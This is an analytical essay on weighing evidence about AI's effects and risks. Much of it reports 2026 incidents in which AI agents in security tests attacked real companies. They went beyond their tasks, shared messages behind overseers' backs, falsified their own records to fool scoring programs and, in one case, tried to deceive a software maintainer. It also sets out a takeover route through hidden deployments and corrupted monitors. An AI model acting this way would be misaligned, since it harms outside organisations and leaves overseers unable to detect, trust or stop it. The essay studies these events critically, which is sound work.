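Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the problem with user counts as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss, most doctors said they used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

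Their argument about user numbers was less convincing. They argued that early growth proves little because ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. But growth stayed strong after that, and OpenAI's weekly user total passed 900 million in February 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by September.

Intensive use is much rarer than casual use. Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that 35 million people a week used OpenAI's agent products, ChatGPT Work and Codex. That is about 3% of the company's weekly users. Earlier in the year, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 users. People can get real value from a free chatbot, so the share who pay is only a rough guide to how much people depend on it.

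### Measuring effects

None of these figures measures what AI has changed. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so researchers have to estimate it, and some methods of doing so are much more trustworthy than others.

The best way to find out what an AI has changed is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the AI. With enough people, the two groups are alike in age, health and everything else, so a difference in results that is too large to be luck must come from the AI or the way people used it. Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish trial of this kind in The Lancet in January 2026, with about 106,000 women who came for breast cancer screening. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. In the interim results, AI had cut the radiologists'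 reading workload by 44%.

Even here, the headline percentage can mislead. It is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. Suppose screening finds 74 cancers and misses 26, and AI then finds 30 more tumors that would never have made anyone ill. The detection rate rises to 104 out of 130, or 80%, but the same 26 women still get a late diagnosis. A fall in the number of cancers that appear between screenings would be better evidence that AI helps patients. In the trial these were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists find more cancers with less work, and weaker evidence that it makes women healthier. It can't show how many hospitals have adopted the method.

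Economists can't randomly assign AI to half of a country's labor market, so they compare groups that differ in how much AI affects their work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they don't present this as a collapse in employment. The gap may not all be due to AI, because exposed jobs differ from others in many ways. Software companies, for example, may have overhired during the pandemic and would have cut back even without AI.

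A gap between groups can also overstate the number of jobs lost. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten move from exposed occupations to unexposed ones. Employment in the exposed occupations is now 18% lower than in the unexposed ones (90 against 110), but all 200 people still have jobs.

Statistics Canada was more skeptical, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. It found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI must explain at least part of the fall in Canada. The Canadian and U.S. findings could both be true, because a weak economy could reduce youth hiring everywhere while AI reduced it further in exposed jobs. Hiring also differs from employment, which depends on how many people leave as well as how many join. Together,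 the studies make it plausible that AI has hurt some young workers in the United States, but they don't support blaming AI for every young person's trouble finding work.

A comparison over time can at least test a prediction. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. So widespread use of AI didn't eliminate the job there. This doesn't show that AI created the extra jobs, because the hospital might have hired even more radiologists without it.

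The weakest evidence is what companies and workers say about themselves. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share no higher than before. "Any effect" includes tiny ones, and a finance director can't see what the profit would have been without AI. The figure is still some evidence, because companies that have spent money on AI have a reason to report success, and most of them didn't. But a company might use its gains to lower prices or improve its service, which would help customers without raising profit.

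Employees are more positive. In organizations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organization works. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* concludes that the benefits are mostly in individual tasks. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's third stage, in which people use the new tool before their organization has adapted to it.

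Companies can also exaggerate what AI has done when they want an excuse. Narayanan says that he and Kapoor examined cases of layoffs blamed on AI, and that in every case the company was under financial pressure and found AI a convenient explanation. When a company blames AI for 1,000 job cuts in a press release, the release documents the cuts but is poor evidence that AI caused them.

### Applying the same standards to present harms

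Claims that AI is already doing serious harm need the same treatment. In each case an investigator has to establish what happened, what part AI played, and how much of the harm would have occurred anyway.

The example in The Nation is Lavender, an AI tool that the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described in 2024 in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army used Lavender to produce lists of people to kill in Gaza early in the war that followed the October 7 attack. According to his report, the army systematically attacked these people at home, usually at night when their families were there, and used other automated systems, including one called "Where's Daddy?", to detect when they had entered the house. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that Lavender was a database for cross-checking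 intelligence.

Both sides accept that Lavender exists and that intelligence staff used it. They disagree about whether it chose people or only helped analysts look them up. Testimony from six officers is substantial evidence that it chose people, though outsiders can't check it against the army's records. If the officers are right, Lavender was in regular use, which is the fourth status level.

How far AI increased the killing is a separate question. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which rights groups and individuals signed, attributes an increase in the speed and scale of military attacks to AI. This is plausible, since a computer can produce names much faster than a team of analysts, but the statement does not measure AI's effect. Testing the claim would require records of how many targets the army approved each day with and without the system, and under what rules.

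The death toll in Gaza can't show how many people died because of AI, since it also reflects decisions that people made. By Abraham's account, the army's strategy was to bomb people in their homes. With the same strategy and a list that analysts compiled by hand, the army might have killed fewer people because it had fewer names, or it might have chosen targets another way and killed as many. The claim that AI helped people kill is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how many died because of it. Those who gave the orders are no less responsible because of that uncertainty or because a computer was used.

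On November 24, 2026, the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download, or illegally resold access to other models.

The NCSC is well placed to notice such a change, and its report puts AI-assisted attacks at least at the level of regular use. But the phrase "a marked rise" doesn't give a rate. Investigators also have to infer that an attacker used AI, for instance from the speed of the commands or from files left on a server. They will miss some cases, and they may find more because they have started to look, so the rise in attacks they attribute to AI could be larger or smaller than the real one.

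It is even harder to say how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. Some attackers would probably have broken into the same companies by older methods, while others may have attacked only because AI made it cheap enough to be worth trying. If AI merely replaced older tools, the total number of break-ins should stay near its earlier trend while the AI-assisted share grows. If AI added new attacks, the total should rise above that trend, provided that victims report break-ins as often as before.

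Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for slow effects gives no reassurance about misuse, and they don't claim that it does. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organizational adoption. A criminal needs no approval from a legal department and can tolerate a tool that usually fails. Kapoor and Narayanan think the harm from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders often work in large organizations that are slow to change. A hospital may take months to install a security update for a flaw that an attacker's agent can exploit within hours.

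These attacks also didn't need the most capable AI. The attackers in the NCSC's account relied partly on cheap open models, not on anything like GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The attackers chose the targets themselves, so the rise is evidence that people are misusing AI, not that AI agents attack without instructions.

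## Judging incidents described as the start of a takeover

People chose the targets in the attacks that the NCSC reported. But in several incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, AI agents taking security tests went after real companies and people that nobody had chosen as targets. Some commentators described the largest incident, the attack on Hugging Face, as a big step toward a takeover or even the start of one.

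### What to ask of an incident

Eight questions cover most of what matters about such an incident:

- Did anyone ask for the act?
- Did the system break out, or did somebody let it out by mistake?
- Were its safeguards on?
- Did it know that people would object?
- Did it hide what it was doing?
- How long did it go on?
- What damage did it do?
- Could people stop it?

If an operator ordered an agent to attack, the attack is not evidence that the agent tends to attack on its own. Breaking through a barrier demonstrates a capability, but if the barrier was missing, the incident shows only that somebody set up the test badly. If the safeguards were off, the incident is weak evidence about what the released product would do.

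The questions about knowledge and hiding matter most for a claim about takeover. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may stop when somebody corrects it, but nobody is in a position to correct one that recognizes the company as real, expects its operators to object and hides the attack. "Knew" here refers to what an agent wrote in its reasoning before it acted, which is useful evidence but can mislead.

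The damage an incident causes is a poor measure of how close it came to a takeover. A faulty payment program can cost a bank millions before an engineer switches it off. An agent that copies itself to a server nobody knows about may be much harder to stop, even though it has harmed no one yet.

| Question | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Four intrusions by Claude models | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
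| Did anyone ask for it? | The task was to attack a specified program, not Hugging Face | The task was to break into a fictional target, with no stated limits on where to look | The task was a hacking challenge, with no request to approach real people |
| Did it break out? | Yes, through flaws that nobody knew about | No, a setup error left the internet open | No, AISI gave it internet access on purpose |
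| Were safeguards on? | Reduced, and nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | Cybersecurity safeguards off, safety training in place | Some off |
| Did it know people would object? | Often | Mixed; one model explained away the evidence that its targets were real | Not established; AISI hadn't spelled out what it prohibited |
| Did it hide? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Anthropic found no attempt | Possibly deceptive toward a person it approached |
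| How long did it last? | July 8 to 19, with earlier signs from May | About 10 to 34 hours per run | Between July 25 and 28 |
| What damage did it do? | Dozens of servers compromised, some private data taken | Credentials and data taken, some records deleted | None known |
| Could people stop it? | Yes, once they noticed | Nobody noticed during the runs | Yes, within about an hour of discovery |

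### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written.

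In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

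OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave messages on a shared internal service, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right string for any task without solving it. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so they could have handed in their answers on the first night. Instead, they spent most of their effort from then on making cheated answers look legitimate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

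Early reports gave a different motive. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. The later finding only partly corrects this. The investigators had an AI classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer, but 89 had also shown interest in finding solutions or other agents' records.

Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed another agent's plan to email a real person for access. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. They found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to.

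At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries. The falsifications the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and the stated aim was always to fool the scoring program. But a person investigating the agents would read the same records, so a method developed to deceive the scorer could also deceive a human. The investigators also can't rule out that they missed subtler falsifications.

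People could stop the agents, but for days nobody at OpenAI knew they needed stopping. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, shut down simultaneously on July 12, probably because an unrelated process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to its own agents, which by then had gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

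### The Claude intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covered 141,006 runs and described three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in records its first search had missed. In all four, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a setup error in an outside partner's test environment gave it access.

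Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. The model then used what it obtained from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding that the company was real and stopping. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

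In July, Anthropic judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it largely withdrew that judgment and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did little to change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the history of the run were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this biased reasoning. Anthropic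 also found that the model was reckless, meaning it was willing to keep trying to solve the task even when that could do harm.

In July, one of Anthropic's reasons for cautious optimism was that the research model had stopped its attack. In reruns, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in these four cases. But when it tested whether its newer monitors would have caught them, one missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's own account can fail even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

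### AISI's tests

Between July 25 and 28, AISI ran a set of cybersecurity tests 122 times on several models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

According to Scientific American, the agents sent people malicious files and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding software. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behavior against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The maintainer rejected the code. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no harm.

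AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. Out-Law reports that AISI had switched off some safeguards, deliberately provided internet access for the test, and not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Because AISI provided that access, the incident is not evidence about whether agents can break out. It is more worrying as evidence of deception, because the agent directed its efforts at a person rather than a scoring program.

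### Competing readings of the Hugging Face attack

People who accept most of these facts still describe the attack on Hugging Face very differently. An adequate interpretation has to explain both how the agents got access to outside systems and what they did once they had it.

Jon Crowcroft sees the incident as a poorly isolated test. Poor isolation explains much of the agents' access, since they shared a service that was connected to the internet. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why OpenAI hadn't simply used machines with no connection. But isolating the agents proved harder than that question suggests. OpenAI had tested the barriers, and the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also rebuilt the shared service in early July, which erased the agents' earlier messages, but a new group was exchanging messages within a day of the restart.

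Hundreds of agents attacked a company they had no instructions to attack. Poor isolation doesn't explain why, since the few agents that declined could reach the same systems.

Riemer and Peter see a failure of security governance, which explains more of what happened. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs. An internal team had seen agents using the messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't know what that meant. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring agents' reasoning in these tests. It estimates that doing so would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

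Governance explains part of the agents' conduct, because someone chose to run the test without ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. OpenAI later found that using them could reduce the model's propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But governance doesn't explain why the model had that propensity.

Others emphasize the agents' single-minded pursuit of the task. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Oliver Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, says the AI treated the internet as one more obstacle and "didn't 'go rogue' in the sci-fi sense". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", an apt name for a system that pursues a wish without the limits the wisher took for granted.

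This fits the early hours of the incident well, but it fits less well with what some agents did later, when they ran experiments that lowered their own chance of passing because the results would help others. OpenAI attributes the later behavior to agents adopting goals from one another. It trains some agents to work in teams and believes the unauthorized messaging was an unintended result of that training.

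Gardels takes the incident as a sign that a "loss-of-control transition" has begun. The term comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who uses it for the point at which an AI system will achieve its objectives regardless of what people want, so that "we no longer have a say in what happens". The July agents didn't reach that point, since they gained nothing on their test and Hugging Face shut them out.

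Russell also describes an earlier transition, after which the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time needed to learn how to prevent it. He says most people he talks to think this transition has already passed, and it is the only one he places in the past in the remarks Gardels quotes. They could well be right, but one break-in isn't enough to show it, because the answer depends on how fast research on AI capabilities and research on control will progress. In his account of the incident, Gardels describes the agents' persistence but leaves out the decisions at OpenAI that gave them the opportunity.

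Cotra (2026), who had seen the records, gives the most alarming reading. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage describes how far AI had moved toward takeover, not how likely a takeover is. The starting point is a single agent that edits a test in order to pass it. By July, more than a thousand agents were cooperating on projects that outlasted any one of them.

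In the rest of the route she describes, agents would set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company, draw newer models into it and corrupt the systems meant to detect it. The company would hand more and more of its work to the agents, and governments and armies would come to depend on the same AI systems. She expects agents to be capable of setting up the hidden deployment within about six months of her August 2026 post, but that estimate doesn't cover the takeover itself.

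She focuses on what the agents did and says little about how they got access. This omission matters less than it seems, because agents that do a company's research need access to its systems. Better isolation of tests therefore wouldn't block the route she describes.

"Halfway" is a weak measure because it depends on which steps one counts and how hard each of them is. Agents could get through most of the steps and still have the hardest one left. The July agents made a start on the first step by going unnoticed for 11 days, but they hadn't begun to corrupt the training of newer models or to make a government dependent on them. Cotra concedes that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term, though she thinks they easily could have if they had been focused on fooling human investigators. She may be right, but that is a prediction about different agents, and how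 much the July incident should raise anyone's estimate of the risk is a separate question.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the breach as much a failure of alignment as a failure of security. A failure of alignment means that the models didn't act as their developers intended. During one training run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common, and training rewarded them. OpenAI says that this may have contributed to what happened in July.

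That seems to me the best available reading, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the part about training, which OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out of the inquiry. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to look for such causes independently, ideally by removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behavior disappears.

### Means, motive and opportunity

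Months before the attack, METR had looked for the conditions that would make something like it possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16 could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

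METR divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents can take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. These correspond roughly to capability, propensity and deployment, and all three have to be present at the same time.

The report found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust, meaning hard for the company to find and shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

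The July incident supports both parts of the finding. The agents weren't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI had started their runs itself, but it hadn't permitted their joint project and didn't know about it. The project wasn't robust, since it depended on runs that OpenAI could end at any time, and the attack faded when the coordinators stopped. Once OpenAI began to investigate, it traced the attack to its own agents within a day. The messages returned after OpenAI erased them, but this isn't a sign of robustness, because the new agents didn't know about the old messages and rediscovered the idea.

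The terms of the companies' participation limit how far readers can rely on the report. Any company could have left the pilot without the public learning of it. The companies could also remove or anonymize nonpublic information about themselves, and METR noted this only where it judged that the omission mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting removals, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said that one reason for these choices was to maintain good working relationships with the companies.

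The companies had no right to approve the report, and METR stands by its conclusions. METR also had access to the companies' most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, which few outsiders get. But the terms are more likely to have made the risk look smaller than larger, because a company with alarming results had the most reason to leave, and nobody outside can tell whether one did.

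### Lessons from a Chimp

Motive is the hardest of METR's three conditions to establish. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that researchers were repeating old mistakes about motive. They compared research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language.

The best-known story from that period is about Washoe, a chimpanzee who made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people took this as a new compound word, but she might equally have been naming the water and then the bird, and one story isn't enough to tell which. Later, Herbert Terrace's team reviewed films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of his signing copied or responded to his teachers' signs.

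Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the research on scheming. It relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked comparison conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and used words such as "wants" and "pretends" that imply a human-like mind. They wanted researchers to state a hypothesis in advance and compare the behavior with a condition in which the hypothesis predicts different behavior. They didn't argue that scheming was impossible.

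The incidents of 2026 answer part of this. Investigators can establish that someone's code ran on Hugging Face's servers without interpreting an agent's mind, and nobody staged the attacks to see whether an AI would turn on outsiders. Loss of control is also a matter of what systems do and whether people can stop them, so the July attack was still a loss of control while it lasted, even when described in plainer terms.

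The available counts also need careful interpretation. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are about 8%, but nearly all the actions came from one model under unusual conditions. Anthropic's first search found six attacking runs among 141,006, a tiny share, but that total includes every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, not only those in which it did. At Hugging Face, over 90% of the 533 agents active during the main phase of the attack took part. Those agents were reading each other's messages, so they are closer to a single group than to 533 separate tests of what an agent will do.

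Anthropic's reruns are the best answer to the warning because they provide the comparison that a story lacks. They showed that Mythos 5's professed belief in a simulation had little influence on its actions, and that the research model's commendable stop wasn't typical. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. This comparison is limited because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the setting was simulated, which was true this time.

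The warning about human-like description still applies. The agents in July wrote about "sacrifice" and "permadeath", and Wijk and colleagues describe some of them as altruistic. A more neutral description is that an agent ran a test likely to ruin its own score after other agents had asked it to. The agent may have been altruistic, or its developers may have trained models to cooperate with other agents and it treated the other agents' messages as instructions. These explanations lead to different predictions, because an agent that follows instructions from strangers might also follow an order to stop.

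The investigators had far too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to find and summarize the important parts. They report that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and may have made the agents look more impressive, better coordinated or less deceptive than they were.

These incidents provide little evidence of scheming in the strict sense. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and most of the deception at OpenAI targeted a scoring program. AISI's case is closer to scheming because the agent may have tried to deceive a person, but it was still trying to solve the challenge AISI had set.

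## What present evidence can show about a future threat

Nobody has seen AI systems seize power that people couldn't take back, so all evidence about a takeover is indirect. It consists of what current agents have done, plus some reason to think that later systems will behave similarly in other settings. People who agree about what happened on Hugging Face's servers can still disagree completely about whether that reason is a good one.

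### Two arguments with a missing premise

To conclude that AI will never permanently escape human control because it never has, one must assume that AI systems have already had a fair chance to escape and that whatever stopped them will last. A bridge that has carried cars for fifty years will probably carry them tomorrow, but its record is poor evidence that it could carry a freight train. In the spring of 2026, METR found that agents inside four AI companies lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust. If so, there would have been no takeover by then whether or not later systems turn out to be dangerous.

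Even when conditions stay the same, a clean record does not rule out rare failures. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs without attacking anyone. An agent that attacked in 0.3% of jobs would have about a 5% chance of the same record (0.997^1000), but over a million jobs it would attack about 3,000 times.

Conversely, a terrible act by an agent in a test shows that agents will do the same everywhere only if the test resembles other settings in the ways that matter, such as the model, its instructions, its safeguards and its opportunities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which one model's behavior did not carry over to another. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and surrounded them with decoys, to see whether a model would attack the security systems around it instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards,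 tried to in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Generalizing from Sol to all AI agents would have led to a wrong prediction about the same company's next model. The 56% figure is also a poor guide to how Sol would behave in an office, because in the test Sol was told to develop attacks and given tasks it might not be able to do honestly. Astra's clean result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has thought of, because OpenAI modeled the test on a failure it already knew about.

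### Likelihood ratios

Most evidence about the future makes a claim somewhat more or less probable without settling it. To work out how much, ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The rule for using it, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

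Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2040. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. If a new piece of evidence is three times as likely in a future where control fails as in one where it holds, the odds become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. If the evidence is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds become 1.2 to 9, or about 12%.

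Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose control fails in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and holds in the other 900. If the evidence turns up in 60% of the futures where control fails and 20% of those where it holds, it turns up in 60 and 180 futures respectively. Control fails in 60 of those 240, or 25%. If the evidence instead turns up in 50% of the futures where control holds, the 180 becomes 450, and control fails in only 60 of 510, or about 12%.

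| Probability before | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 75% | 55% |

The rows differ because they start from different probabilities, and the likelihood ratio determines only how far the evidence moves each one. Evidence can also lower a probability, so "it hasn't happened yet" can be a sound argument. If a quiet year is slightly more likely in futures where control holds than in those where it fails, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, one quiet year lowers a 10% probability to about 9%.

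### Same facts, different ratios

The arithmetic is easy, but people have to estimate the ratio and often disagree about it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about risk.

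Two engineers can accept every finding about the Hugging Face attack, both start with a 10% probability that AI will not stay controllable, and still end with different estimates. One thinks such an attack would be unusual if AI were going to stay controllable, because hundreds of agents recognized that they were outside their task and carried on. She uses a likelihood ratio of 3 and ends at 25%. The other thinks the attack was nearly as likely in a future where companies fix the problem, because any young industry has embarrassing accidents before it learns to prevent them. He uses a ratio of 1.2 and ends at 12%.

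More detail about July won't necessarily lead the two engineers to agree. They need evidence on whether companies can fix the problem, since that is what they disagree about. The decoy test provides a little. The second engineer will count Astra's result as a sign that training works. The first may reply that training could equally have taught the model to recognize decoys, so the result was likely whether or not the problem was fixed and should barely change her mind. A good next step would be to test Astra on temptations that look nothing like the ones in July.

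A similar disagreement followed METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly with help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the assessment was the most influential new evidence behind a wave of alarm, but one skeptic of rapid self-improvement wrote that it "is missing too much". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress, hardly changed his mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks people who did change their minds what they had expected METR to find.

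His question has a mathematical basis. Someone who was already 90% sure of what a report would find can't learn much when the report confirms it. If she gave some outcome a 10% probability, the finding can raise that to at most 10% divided by 90%, or about 11%. But not everyone had expected a doubling. Mowshowitz himself reports, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, so a large update was reasonable for Greenblatt.

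### Several incidents with one cause

When pieces of evidence are independent, you multiply their likelihood ratios. Four independent incidents with a ratio of 3 each would give a combined ratio of 81, which raises a probability of 10% to 90%. But if all four have the same cause, the last three add nothing to the first, and the probability rises only to 25%.

Anthropic's four intrusions are only partly independent evidence, because they shared a setup error but involved four different models. If the first has a ratio of 3 and each of the others has a ratio of only 1.2, the result is about 37%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between 37% and 90% shows how much the result depends on whether the incidents share a cause.

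The timing of incident reports also depends on when people look for incidents. Anthropic's reports followed OpenAI's closely because OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the search, so the timing isn't evidence that agents suddenly became more dangerous that summer.

### Extending a trend

Another way to reason about the future is to measure something repeatedly and extend the line. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, is the measure people most often use for this. Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours in the spring of 2026. A working month is 167 hours, so getting there takes

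log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

Counting from April 2026, agents would be able to complete tasks a working month long in about 14 months (around June 2027) if the length of task they can handle doubles every four months, or in about 24 months (around April 2028) if it doubles every seven.

METR has published doubling times that cover an even wider range. Its January 29 estimates show that they depend on which years one counts (METR, 2026).

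| Period | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 22 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

The most recent period is the most relevant if the trend has changed, but it contains the fewest models, so chance affects it most. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. Since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's older set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The new set lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper without any change in the models.

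The starting point is uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for errors in its figures for how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time would also change if the error affected only long tasks instead of scaling every horizon by the same factor. METR had timed people on just 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

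The required success rate makes a bigger difference. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that 50% is a low bar and that the graph therefore doesn't address reliability. Naam reads METR's chart as showing a horizon of about four hours for Mythos Preview at 80% success. Reaching a working month from there would take 5.4 doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one.

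### Why a trend may bend

An exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 well, and much better than a straight line did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this can't rule out a slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential. Small differences in the data would therefore produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

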